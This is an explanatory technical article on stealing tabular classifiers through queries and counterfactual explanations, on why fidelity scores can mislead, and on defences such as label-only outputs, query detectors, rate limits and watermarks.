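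For a linear classifier, one counterfactual can be enough to find the entire boundary. The lender that uses logistic regression, again with incomes divided by 100, refuses an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt ratio of 0.2. The counterfactual is the nearest row on the boundary, with an income of 28 and a ratio of 0.16. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the changes, +0.08 in scaled income and −0.04 in debt ratio, are proportional to the weights. The weight on income is therefore −2 times the weight on debt ratio, and the boundary is the line through the counterfactual with weights in that ratio.

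Otto and colleagues prove that one exact counterfactual recovers any linear classifier if the service uses a smooth distance measure, such as straight-line distance. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes in each column, a counterfactual reveals less, because the nearest one usually changes a single column. For the applicant above, it would raise the income to 30 and leave the debt ratio unchanged, so the attacker would learn one boundary point but not the weight on debt. With such distances, recovering a classifier with d columns takes up to d + 1 counterfactuals. For 64 columns, that is up to 65 counterfactuals, compared with about 512 labels for bisection. These results assume that the service finds the exact nearest row and accepts any real number in every column.

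### Training a surrogate on counterfactuals

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) presented the first attack of this kind. The attacker sends rows, receives a label and a counterfactual for each, and trains S on both. The targets were neural networks trained on three tables, and the counterfactuals came from DiCE, which searches for them approximately. With 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the targets on about 94% to 95% of test rows for Adult, 92% to 94% for COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and 98% to 99% for credit card defaults.

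The paper compares these scores with those of copies trained on labels alone, which did much worse even with more queries. On Adult, 8,059 labels gave 81.3% agreement. But that baseline looks broken, because its copies' test accuracy was 76.06% on Adult and 77.86% on credit card defaults, about what a model would score by always predicting the more common class. Counterfactuals give the attacker a row from each class with every query, so part of the benefit probably comes from balanced training data, and class weights could have a similar effect.

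The attack worked better with realistic queries. On the Adult dataset, agreement after 1,000 queries was about 93% when the attacker knew how the values in each column were distributed, and 84% to 86% when the attacker drew rows uniformly.

Treating a counterfactual as an ordinary approved row also puts S's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose M refuses an income of 20 and the service returns a counterfactual of 30, M's true limit. A decision tree with one split puts its threshold halfway, at 25, and approves people whom M refuses. This *boundary shift* is worst when the service explains only refusals, as a lender might, because then no refused row is close to the limit.

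DualCF, a 2022 attack, avoids the shift by asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. In the example, this second counterfactual is a refused applicant with an income just under 30, so S's threshold ends up almost equal to M's. But the attack requires a service that also explains approvals.

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, correct the shift using explanations of refusals alone. Their attack gives each counterfactual a label of 0.5, halfway between refusal and approval, and changes the loss used to train S. If S gives the counterfactual a probability p of approval below 0.5, the loss is

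0.5 · ln(0.5/p) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/(1 − p))

and otherwise it is zero. At p = 0.3 the loss is 0.087. An ordinary loss for an approved row is still 0.69 at p = 0.5 and keeps falling as S becomes more certain, which pushes S's boundary away from the counterfactual. The new loss stops pushing once the counterfactual is on S's boundary. It also tolerates counterfactuals that lie further inside the approved region, which imperfect search tools often return.

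With 400 queries and a surrogate similar in design to the target, the new loss raised agreement with the target on test rows from 91% to 94% for Adult, from 92% to 96% for COMPAS, from 89% to 99% for credit card defaults and from 91% to 96% for home loans. The scores varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points for the credit card baseline. The loss is designed for models that output probabilities, but an attacker training a decision tree could instead place the split at the counterfactual's value.

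More columns make this kind of copying harder when the boundary is curved. Dissanayake and Dutta analyse a smooth boundary around a convex approved region. If the attacker draws a flat surface through each of n nearest counterfactuals, the average error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d − 1)) for d columns. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many counterfactuals with three columns and 32 times as many with 11.

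### Recovering a tree exactly

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use counterfactuals to make exact copies of decision trees and random forests. Their tree reconstruction attack starts with a box that contains every possible row, and repeats these steps for each box:

1. Query the row at the centre of the box and ask for its nearest counterfactual *inside the box*.
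2. If there is one, split the box at the value of each column that changed.
3. If there is none, every row in the box has the same label, and the box is finished.

On the lender's tree, with incomes divided by 100, the attack takes five queries:

| Box | Centre (income, debt ratio) | Label | Nearest counterfactual in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0.50, 0.50 | refused | ratio 0.4 | split at ratio 0.4 |
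| Ratio above 0.4 | 0.50, 0.70 | refused | none | finished |
| Ratio up to 0.4 | 0.50, 0.20 | approved | income just under 0.3 | split at income 0.3 |
| Ratio up to 0.4, income under 0.3 | 0.15, 0.20 | refused | none | finished |
| Ratio up to 0.4, income at least 0.3 | 0.65, 0.20 | approved | none | finished |

The copy agrees with M on every possible applicant, and the attacker knows this. Ordinary retraining can't provide that certainty, because the retrained copy might disagree with M on an untested row. The attacker can also stop early and use the unfinished tree as an approximate copy.

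Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on random forests of 5 to 100 trees, trained on COMPAS. It recovered them exactly with an average of 74 to 148 queries, though they had about 490 to 9,150 nodes. Surrogates trained on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries and reached 98% to 100% fidelity. Large forests contain a lot of redundancy, and a much smaller tree can give exactly the same labels.

COMPAS is an easy case, though. This version has only five columns, three yes/no and two whole-number, so the forest has few distinct rows to separate. In the worst case, the number of queries multiplies with each extra column, and ten columns with nine cut-offs each could take 20 billion queries. Khouna and colleagues also tested single decision trees on wider tables. On the two widest, with 41 and 43 columns, the advantage over the older leaf-identifier attack was smaller for large trees.

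The attack also needs a service that finds the true nearest counterfactual, searches only within a box the attacker chooses, and reliably reports when the box contains none. Magara and colleagues say that deployed explanation services rarely meet the box requirement. A lender that let applicants set limits on each column, such as an income they can't exceed, would nearly meet it. But if the lender's approximate search missed a counterfactual, the attacker would wrongly mark the box as finished.

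A service that returns approximate counterfactuals may still help an attacker who retrains a surrogate. Khouna and colleagues found that surrogates usually learned more from DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and didn't all lie on the decision boundary.

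## When does a high fidelity score mislead?

If a lender's classifier M refuses only 50 of every 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity F of 95%. It misses every refusal, and refusals are the decisions a fraudster or an auditor most wants to predict. F gives every applicant equal weight, so it can be high even when the surrogate gets every case of the rare label wrong.

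The table compares that surrogate with two others on the same 1,000 applicants.

| Surrogate | Agreement on M's 950 approvals | Agreement on M's 50 refusals | F | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Refuses 50 people at random | 95% | 5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| Finds 40 of the refusals and wrongly refuses 40 others | 95.8% | 80% | 95.0% | 0.59 |

The first and last surrogates have the same F, but only the last is useful for predicting refusals, as splitting the agreement by M's label shows. Averaging the agreement percentages for the two labels gives a balanced agreement, the counterpart of the balanced error that Unceta and colleagues use. It is 50% for both surrogates that ignore the application.

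Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is F, and p_e is how often the models would agree if each kept its own approval rate but their labels were unrelated. M approves 95% of applicants and the last surrogate approves 92%, so by chance both would approve 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% of applicants and both would refuse 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4%. So p_e is 87.8%, and κ is (95 − 87.8)/(100 − 87.8) = 0.59. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

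*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for judging medical data, warns that kappa depends on how common each label is and becomes unstable when one is rare. If M refused half of all applicants and the last surrogate still agreed with it on 95.8% of approvals and 80% of refusals, kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.76. In a test of only 100 applicants with five refusals, missing one more refusal would lower kappa from 0.59 to 0.47. *Metric Hub* recommends reporting the plain percentage agreement and a confidence interval alongside kappa.

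Agreement on each label is easier to interpret, but its precision depends on the number of rows with that label. The 95% interval around 80% agreement on 50 refusals is about ±11 points, while the interval around F on all 1,000 applicants is only ±1.4 points. Narrowing the refusal interval to ±5 points takes about 250 refusals, or about 5,000 applicants drawn at random. An owner with logs can collect the refusals directly.

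Some surrogates give every row the same label. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items linked in a network. One attack used only labels and no real data. On a network of computer products, they ran it three times at each of four budgets, from 1,375 to 13,752 queries. Every run produced a surrogate that predicted a single class, and the average fidelity was 28.4% at every budget. In a repeat with ten runs per budget, three surrogates collapsed this way at 1,375 queries and six at 13,752. The failure was visible because no class dominated the target's predictions and the same average kept recurring. If the target were a lender's model that refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 95%.

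### A credit table without a baseline

This matters when comparing TabKD, the attack that generates rows to cover every pair of columns, with competing methods. In the Credit dataset, about 78% of customers did not default. The table below gives some of Pereira and colleagues' results for it, including AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. CF is a baseline that trains on counterfactuals.

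| Target | Attack | Copy's accuracy | Copy's AUC | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | StealML | 77.8% | 52.0% | 90.9% |
| Neural network | CF | 77.8% | 75.2% | 89.7% |
| Neural network | TabKD | 80.3% | 65.1% | 97.0% |
| Random forest | CF | 77.3% | 77.4% | 87.5% |
| Random forest | TabKD | 74.5% | 49.0% | 87.7% |

StealML's copy agrees with the target on 90.9% of rows, yet it barely separates defaulters from other customers. Its accuracy is the same as that of a model that predicts "no default" for everyone. Such a model would reach 90.9% agreement if the target predicted default for 9.1% of customers, which is plausible because cautious classifiers often flag fewer defaulters than there are. StealML's copy may not always predict "no default", because its F1 score is 52.9%, and a model that did would score only about 44% if F1 is averaged over the two classes.

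Pereira and colleagues publish neither the target's share of predicted defaults nor the agreement of a constant model, so readers can't tell how much of the 90.9% reflects learning. If a constant model did score 90.9%, TabKD's 97.0% would mean it removed about two thirds of the remaining disagreement. In the random forest results, TabKD leads CF by 0.2 points of agreement, but its AUC is below 50% and CF's is 77.4%. An auditor who needed a copy that ranks customers by risk would choose CF.

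### Accuracy and fidelity must fit together

Published scores can also contradict each other. The limit that fidelity places on the gap between the accuracies of S and M exposes some of these contradictions. On the same test rows,

|Acc(S) − Acc(M)| ≤ 1 − F

To prove it, write the difference in accuracy as a sum over the n test rows, where y is the true label:

Acc(S) − Acc(M) = (1/n) · Σ (1[S(x) = y] − 1[M(x) = y])

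On a row where the two models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the term is 0. On each of the other (1 − F)·n rows, the term is −1, 0 or 1. The sum therefore lies between −(1 − F)·n and (1 − F)·n, and dividing by n gives the result.

A copy's accuracy and fidelity therefore give a range for the target's accuracy, even if the paper doesn't report it. Pereira and colleagues don't report it, so the table applies the inequality to their results for a neural network trained on Mushroom.

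| Attack | Copy's accuracy | Agreement | Implied accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealML | 73.0% | 94.0% | 67.0–79.0% |
| TabExtractor | 72.5% | 90.5% | 63.0–82.0% |
| CF | 57.0% | 63.0% | 20.0–94.0% |
| DualCF | 74.5% | 90.0% | 64.5–84.5% |
| DivTheft | 77.0% | 93.0% | 70.0–84.0% |
| TabKD | 92.1% | 96.5% | 88.6–95.6% |

The five baselines' scores are consistent with one another if the target's accuracy was between 70% and 79%, but TabKD's scores are possible only if it was at least 88.6%. The six sets of scores therefore can't all come from the same target on the same test set. Rounding is far too small to explain a gap of 9.6 points, and averaging over several runs can't explain it because the inequality also holds for averages.

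The baselines may have been scored on a smaller test set than TabKD. On Mushroom, all their accuracy and agreement scores against the first three targets end in .0 or .5, as they would with 200 test rows. TabKD's 92.1% is not a multiple of 0.5, and Pereira and colleagues describe a test set of 20%, which would be about 1,600 of Mushroom's 8,000 rows. A smaller test set alone wouldn't explain the gap, since a score of 79% or less on 200 random rows would be more than four standard errors below the target's 88.6% accuracy. A separately trained target or differently prepared data would explain it better.

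Among the other 15 combinations of table and target, only one fails the same check. For boosted trees on Breast Cancer, TabExtractor's scores imply a target accuracy of at most 91.3%, while TabKD's imply at least 92.1%. The gap amounts to less than one test row, so it is only a weak sign of a problem. Passing the check doesn't prove that scores are right, because most of the implied ranges are wide. But the Mushroom results for neural networks can't be used to rank TabKD against its rivals until someone reruns all six attacks against one target and scores them on the same rows.

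### Does the target's accuracy limit fidelity?

Under the inequality, a copy can match an inaccurate target perfectly, but experiments on images suggest that this is hard. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked three CIFAR-10 photo classifiers that returned only labels. The table gives results for copies that had the same design as the target and were made using 45,000 queries from the same dataset.

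| Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where the target is right | Agreement where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, a small network | 91.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.6% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on other photos | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

Fidelity came close to the target's accuracy each time but stayed below it. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity, because copies learn its correct answers far more easily than its mistakes. If A is the target's accuracy, a the agreement on rows it gets right and b the agreement on rows it gets wrong, then

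F = A·a + (1 − A)·b

A copy's fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy when the target's mistakes that it reproduces outnumber the target's correct answers that it misses. In one reported result, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached 91.95% fidelity, while SimpleNet's accuracy was 91.76%.

LoMime, the label-only attack that alters a few real rows to make its queries, went much further. Its copy of the Purchase target reached a fidelity of 96.2%, although the target was right on only 65.1% of the test rows. Even if the copy matched the target on all of those rows, the remaining 31.1 points of fidelity must have come from the 34.9% of rows that the target got wrong. The copy therefore gave the same wrong label as the target on at least 89% of the target's mistakes, although each row had 99 possible wrong labels. The same calculation gives at least 78% for the best copy on Location and 77% on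 Texas Hospital.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast:

- **Queries.** The image attackers sent no more queries than the target had training images. LoMime sent up to 100 per training row, and its fidelity on Purchase passed the target's accuracy somewhere between one and ten. On Texas Hospital, however, one query per row was already enough.
- **Which mistakes the attacker saw.** The image attackers in the table drew their queries from the dataset that trained the target. A target labels most of its own training images correctly, so the answers may have contained few mistakes to learn from. LoMime's altered rows were not training rows.
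- **Outside knowledge.** Copies pretrained on other photos can correct a weak target. The ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet classified 96.3% of the photos correctly, 4.5 points more than SimpleNet itself. LoMime's method has no comparable source of true labels.
- **The mistakes themselves.** A target that is wrong on a third of new rows probably makes its mistakes over large regions of the input space, where many queries land. The mistakes of a 97% accurate image classifier are rarer and perhaps more scattered.

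Neither group tested these explanations. Training copies of one tabular target with different numbers of queries, and reporting a and b separately, would show how much the first explanation matters.

### Easy rows raise the score

When the task is easy, models agree on most rows without any copying. If two companies each train a classifier that is right on 97% of rows, the two agree on at least 94%. So 95% fidelity to one of these classifiers would be weak evidence that a surrogate had learned anything specific to it. Agreement on the target's mistakes is better evidence, because a separately trained model is less likely to make the same ones. Measuring this agreement requires the true labels.

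Attackers can also overestimate fidelity by testing a copy on rows they generated themselves. In one experiment, Oliynyk and colleagues generated photos with Stable Diffusion, sent most of them to the target as queries and held back 5,000 to check the copy. With 45,000 queries, a copy of the most accurate target agreed with it on 97.5% of the held-back photos but only 74.0% of real test photos. When the attacker instead used CINIC-10, a harder collection of photos, the held-back photos underestimated fidelity. The copy agreed with the target on 83.5% of them and 91.8% of the real test photos. A score on generated rows could mislead a tabular attacker in the same way, as well as an auditor who accepts it.

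In their review of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz and colleagues point out that a surrogate can have high fidelity on natural test rows and still miss branches of a decision tree that those rows never reach. Suppose the lender's tree has a special rule for applicants with incomes over 500 and no applicant in D_N earns that much. A surrogate without the rule can misclassify such applicants without lowering F.

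### Many copies with the same score

Many surrogates usually fit an attacker's labels, and two with the same fidelity can disagree with M about different people. If both have a fidelity of 95%, each disagrees with M on 5% of rows, so they can disagree with each other on up to 10%. The scores don't show which people each surrogate classifies differently from M.

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (June 2026), Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji measured how much this matters. Using US census data, they predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000, has a job, or has stayed in the same home for a year. For each of these three tasks, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, then copied it with a network of the same design, using either the Knockoff Nets procedure or training on the probabilities the target returned for a fixed set of rows.

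They then made variants of each copy with *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's neurons. They tried ten shares, from 1% to 10%, and made 5,000 variants with each. Two measures compare the variants with a reference model:

- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of people on whom any single variant disagrees with the reference.
- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one variant disagrees with it.

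Fidelity stayed high, above 91% on all three tasks with Knockoff Nets. With the other method, it was above 94% on two tasks and mostly above 85% on income. The table gives the results for dropout shares up to 3%, where the variants are closest to the original copy.

| Task | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 8–10% | 20–74% |
| Employment | 3.8–5% | 28–65% |
| Same home for a year | close to 0% | 40–100% |

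The ambiguity figures depend heavily on the number of variants. If each variant independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a given person's label, the chance that at least one of 5,000 changes it is 99.3%. Ambiguity on the last task can therefore reach 100% even though each variant disagrees with the reference on only a tiny share of people. An attacker will usually deploy one copy, so discrepancy is closer to what the attacker's customers would experience. For someone studying individual decisions, a more useful figure would be the share of people whose label changes in, say, at least a tenth of the variants.

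The discrepancy on income is still large enough to matter, because variants of a copy that agrees with the target on most people can change the prediction for up to one person in ten. Baltz and colleagues also measured differences between white and Black people in the rate of positive predictions, both overall and among people whose true outcome was positive. These differences changed from one variant to another, most clearly for income and employment. High overall fidelity doesn't rule this out. Suppose a copy disagrees with M on 50 of 1,000 applicants, and all 50 belong to a minority group of 100. The copy's fidelity is 95% overall but 50% within the group, and its approval rate for the group could be as much as 50 percentage points lower than M's. An auditor who uses a copy to check a lender for discrimination should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group.

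These experiments may understate how much copies differ. The variants for each attack and task all come from one copy, and separately trained copies might differ more. Baltz and colleagues also gave every copy the target's own design, and they expect a mismatch to increase the differences. The experiments may also overstate the differences, because a variant with some of its neurons switched off is a slightly damaged copy that a careful attacker would have no reason to deploy. Retraining the surrogate several times on the same answers would avoid relying on a single copy or on damaged variants, and would use no extra queries.

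### Does fidelity predict what a copy reveals?

Membership inference, one reason to copy a classifier, relies on overfitting. When a network has memorised its training rows, as LoMime's targets have, those rows usually lie further from the decision boundary than new ones. The attacker therefore uses S to measure how far a person's row must move before its label changes, and guesses that the person was in D_M if the distance is large.

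Oksuz and colleagues state the rule in reverse, calling a row a member if its distance is *below* the threshold. This is probably a slip, and they ran the attack with a standard software library.

The attack's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training row above a random row outside the training set. The last column of the table gives the attack's margin over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) on the copy as a percentage of its margin on M. For example, an AUC of 0.836 on the copy is 0.336 above guessing, which is 86% of the 0.392 margin on M.

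| Table and queries | Fidelity | AUC using S | AUC using M | Margin retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, 1,000 | 0.474 | 0.590 | 0.892 | 23% |
| Location, 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 86% |
| Location, 100,000 | 0.913 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 101% |
| Purchase, 10,000 | 0.592 | 0.566 | 0.873 | 18% |
| Purchase, 100,000 | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.873 | 58% |
| Purchase, 1,000,000 | 0.962 | 0.865 | 0.873 | 98% |
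| Texas Hospital, 10,000 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.842 | 6% |
| Texas Hospital, 100,000 | 0.780 | 0.716 | 0.842 | 63% |
| Texas Hospital, 1,000,000 | 0.886 | 0.811 | 0.842 | 91% |

Within each table, a copy with higher fidelity reveals more about which records were in the training data, but fidelity is a poor guide for comparing tables. A fidelity of about 0.77 gave the attacker most of the available membership information on Location (an AUC of 0.836) but much less on Texas Hospital (0.716). An owner therefore can't use another dataset's results to choose a safe level of fidelity.

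Part of the reason may be that F leaves out the target's training rows, while membership inference depends on how S treats those rows compared with others. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that partial copying is enough for data with fewer columns, and that Purchase and Texas Hospital need a fidelity above 0.85. But on Purchase, for example, fidelity jumps from 0.727 to 0.962 between the last two budgets, so the results don't show where between those values a threshold would lie.

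LoMime's text on Purchase also does not match its table. The text lists an attack accuracy of 0.850 and an AUC of 0.865 for the copy made with 100,000 queries, and LoMime concludes that attackers can recover most of the leak with far fewer queries. In the table, those figures belong to the copy made with a million queries, and the copy made with 100,000 has an attack accuracy of 0.680 and an AUC of 0.715. The plotted curves match the table, so the conclusion in the text rests on a query count that is ten times too low.

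According to the abstract, the copy's membership accuracy is within about 1% of the target's. This holds for the best copies on Location and Purchase, but on Texas Hospital the best copy scored 0.766 and the target 0.810, a gap of 4.4 points.

AUC can mislead too, because it averages over all thresholds. Someone trying to prove that a particular patient was in a hospital's training data needs a threshold with very few false alarms. On Texas Hospital, the copy remained clearly worse than the target at such thresholds, even with a million queries and a fidelity of 0.886.

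## What can the owner of the classifier do?

The easiest defence is to return only the predicted class. An attacker then can't solve for a logistic regression's coefficients from a few dozen probabilities, and needs more queries to copy most other models. But the LoMime attack reached 96.2% fidelity on the Purchase table from labels alone, although it took a million queries.

Studies disagree about how much fidelity the attacker loses at a fixed query budget when the owner returns labels instead of probabilities. For image classifiers, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) found almost no effect on agreement, while *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) found a large drop in fidelity. With 50,000 public photos as queries, *HODA*'s copies of a ten-class target reached 80% to 81% fidelity from probabilities and 68% to 72% from labels. For a 100-class target, the figures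 were 55% to 65% and 25% to 35%. The gap may be wider with 100 classes because a list of probabilities also ranks the 99 classes that the target did not predict. The probability from a lender's two-class model gives no such ranking, but it still shows how far an applicant is from the decision boundary.

Returning only labels also hurts honest customers, who can no longer tell whether they were refused narrowly or clearly. Withholding explanations as well adds little protection against an attacker who can compute LIME's bin edges from a few rows of their own data.

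### Training the target differently

Oksuz and colleagues tested three defences on the Location table. They retrained the target with each one and ran their label-only attack again.

- **DP-SGD** limits how much any single training row can change the model at each step, and adds random noise. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy.
- **Dropout** switches off random neurons, here during training.
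- **L2 regularisation** penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising rows.

The table gives the weakest and strongest setting of each. The last column is the AUC of membership inference run on the surrogate.

| Defence | Target's test accuracy | Target's agreement with the undefended target | Surrogate's fidelity to the target it attacked | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
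| None | 60.8% | – | 91.3% | 0.896 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 200 | 60.9% | 71.7% | 85.0% | 0.831 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 20 | 60.0% | 66.0% | 85.4% | 0.735 |
| Dropout, 20% | 61.9% | 86.8% | 90.8% | 0.844 |
| Dropout, 80% | 61.3% | 80.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 |
| L2, weakest | 62.9% | 85.4% | 91.6% | 0.855 |
| L2, strongest | 66.6% | 81.0% | 91.6% | 0.830 |

DP-SGD at ε = 20 made the surrogate much less useful for membership inference, but the surrogate still matched the defended target on 85.4% of rows. Fidelity stayed between 85.0% and 86.1% at all four values of ε, so more noise didn't make copying harder. The formal guarantee at ε = 20 is also very weak, because it allows one person's row to change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million. The lower membership inference AUC for this attack therefore gives little assurance against a better one.

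DP-SGD lowered test accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points in Oksuz and colleagues' experiments, although they describe the loss of utility as notable. At ε = 100, accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence. Even if D_N held all 3,260 unused Location rows, the 95% interval around each accuracy would be about ±1.7 points, which is wider than the drop. A clearer drawback is that the target trained at ε = 20 labelled 34% of rows differently from the undefended target. Many of those changes must replace one wrong label with another, because accuracy barely moved.

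Under every dropout and L2 setting, surrogates scored between 90.8% and 92.7% fidelity to the targets that the attacker queried, about the same as with no defence. The paper concludes that L2 regularisation gradually reduces extraction fidelity, but it bases this on comparing each surrogate with the *undefended* target, which the attacker never queries.

L2 regularisation still looks worthwhile, since the strongest setting raised test accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered the membership AUC. However, Oksuz and colleagues deliberately let their target models memorise the training rows, so an owner whose model already generalises well should expect a smaller gain. All of these results come from one table.

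Tasumi and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which DP-SGD provides, as a defence against queries drawn from published statistics. They argue that it would widen the gap between those statistics and the target's training data, but they did not test it.

### Watching for suspicious queries

A series of queries can look suspicious even when each row in it is ordinary. PRADA monitors every client separately:

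1. For each new query, measure the distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that got the same label.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, calculate how closely they follow a bell curve. The score, W, is 1 for a perfect fit.
3. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

The distances between ordinary queries tend to be spread smoothly, while an attacker who repeatedly alters earlier queries by a fixed step produces many nearly equal distances. PRADA uses this difference to detect attacks. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it detected the attack by Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries, soon after the attack began altering its first 100 images. It detected a line-search attack, which started with 5,000 random queries, after 5,560 queries.

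HODA measures how hard each query is for the target. The owner saves 5 or 11 snapshots of the model during training. A query is easy if an early snapshot gives it the final label and later ones keep it, and hard if the label settles late. Most ordinary images are easy for the target, and most images that an attacker generates or takes from elsewhere are hard. HODA compares each account's mix of easy and hard queries with the usual mix. With 11 snapshots and 100 queries per account, it detected every simulated attacker and wrongly flagged 0.02% of simulated customers. In the same experiments on a ten-class target, PRADA needed 500 queries to detect 94% to 97% of the attackers who altered images, and it detected fewer than 5% of those who sent public photos.

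Even a low false-alarm rate can flag more innocent customers than attackers. If a service has 100,000 customers and two attackers, a rate of 0.02% flags 20 innocent customers. The rate is likely to be higher in practice, because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues mostly simulated customers with images from the same collection they used to set the threshold. A lender may have a broker who handles only farmers and whose applications look unusual for that reason alone.

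Customers can also have good reasons to send similar rows. Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on photos of road signs taken by an approaching car, where each picture closely resembles the one before. A threshold strict enough to catch all four attacks on the road-sign classifier caused many false alarms on these photos, and a looser one missed an attack. A loan broker who lowers the requested amount step by step until the lender approves would create the same problem.

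Both detectors judge one account at a time, so an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts leaves less evidence in each. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts defeat PRADA. Mixing in ordinary queries also delays detection. When 90% of an attacker's queries were ordinary, HODA missed some attacks even after the longest monitoring period tested, although the attacker had to send ten times as many queries to get the same number of useful answers. Querying slowly helps an attacker avoid detection if the detector discards its records every day, but helps much less if it keeps each account's history. Linking accounts that share payment details or identity documents would let the detector combine some of the evidence spread across them.

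The published tests of PRADA and HODA use images. The closest work on tables is an earlier warning system for decision trees, which estimates how much of the input space clients have explored. Juuti and colleagues note that its designers never measured its false-alarm rate, which could be high because honest clients may also explore widely. To use PRADA on a table, the owner would need a sensible distance between rows with mixed units and categories. HODA needs snapshots of the model during training, which boosted trees could supply (after 20 trees, 40 trees and so on) but a single decision tree could not. HODA is also designed to detect attackers with few or no real rows, whereas a tabular attacker may hold genuine records that look like any other customer's.

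An owner also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking the client or returning the second or third most likely class to spoil the copy. A lender that altered its predictions this way after a false alarm would refuse people it should approve, so manual review is safer.

### Rate limits

A cap on queries protects some classifiers far better than others. Suppose a service allows 500 queries a day per account. The label-only attack on Location would take 20 days to reach 76.9% fidelity and 200 days to reach 91.3%. But it would take only two days to collect the 1,000 labels that were enough to copy a two-class logistic regression with 99.4% fidelity in Gaikwad's experiment on census records.

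The cap also has to suit honest customers. A bank branch that handles 40 applications a day doesn't need 500 queries, so an owner can set each account's limit from its past use. The total across accounts also matters, for the same reason as in detection. Slow attacks are also more likely to span a retraining of M, which leaves some of the attacker's stored labels out of date.

### Watermarks: proof after the fact

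A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise their model later. The owner usually picks some *trigger* rows and trains M to give them unusual labels. If a suspect's model gives the same unusual labels far more often than unrelated models do, that is evidence of copying. Watermarking does not prevent copying, and it cannot catch a fraudster who uses S privately, because the owner must be able to query the suspect's model.

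Several watermarks exist for tabular models:

- Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles*, hide a string of 0s and 1s in a random forest, one digit per tree. On the trigger rows, trees with a 0 are right and trees with a 1 are wrong.
- Chung, Lao and Zhao (2025), in *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, adjust the existing trees of a boosted model until chosen rows get wrong labels. On six tables, the mark mostly survived further training.
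- Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *High-fidelity backdoor watermark embedding framework for classification models in heterogeneous tabular data*, handle tables that mix numbers and categories. Across five datasets and eight model types, they report 98.3% watermark accuracy and an average loss of less than 0.018 in the model's accuracy.

These tests mostly concern a thief who has the model itself. Calzavara and colleagues assume that the thief has the forest and leaves it unchanged, and their check needs each tree's prediction. An attacker who sees only labels learns the result of the vote and grows different trees, and nothing makes those trees follow the owner's signature. Chung and colleagues test whether the mark survives further training, and Wei and colleagues report that their mark resists attempts to remove or overwrite it.

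A surrogate trained on labels can learn the watermark only if some of the attacker's queries fall in the watermarked region. Suppose the lender makes M approve anyone with an income between 5 and 6 and a debt ratio between 0.95 and 0.96. With incomes up to 100, that region covers one in 10,000 possible applicants, and 1,000 uniform queries would all miss it about 90% of the time. The surrogate would then refuse those applicants, so the lender would not find its watermark there.

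Experiments outside tabular data support this. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports training new surrogates on labels alone to copy classifiers that represent inputs as very long vectors. The copies agreed closely with their targets on all four datasets, but every watermark check failed, with trigger matches at about chance level. Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on graph neural networks. All four worked on the target, but the verification rates for three of them fell to 0%, 10.0% and 14.7% on the copy.

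*DAWN* (2019) puts a watermark in the model's answers. A component in front of the model gives wrong labels to a small share of each client's queries, and repeats the same wrong label if the client sends the same row again. A surrogate trained on the answers may learn these errors, and the owner can later check a suspect model for them. The method works better against surrogates that fit every label, as a fully grown decision tree does. A logistic regression would probably ignore a few isolated errors. Honest customers also receive wrong labels. A lender that altered one answer in 200 would give wrong decisions to 50 of every 10,000 applicants.

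*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) presents a watermark meant to survive extraction. The owner teaches the model an extra class made from unrelated data. The paper reports at least 70.15% watermark success in extracted models, even after an attempt to remove the mark. The same removal method cut the success of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%.

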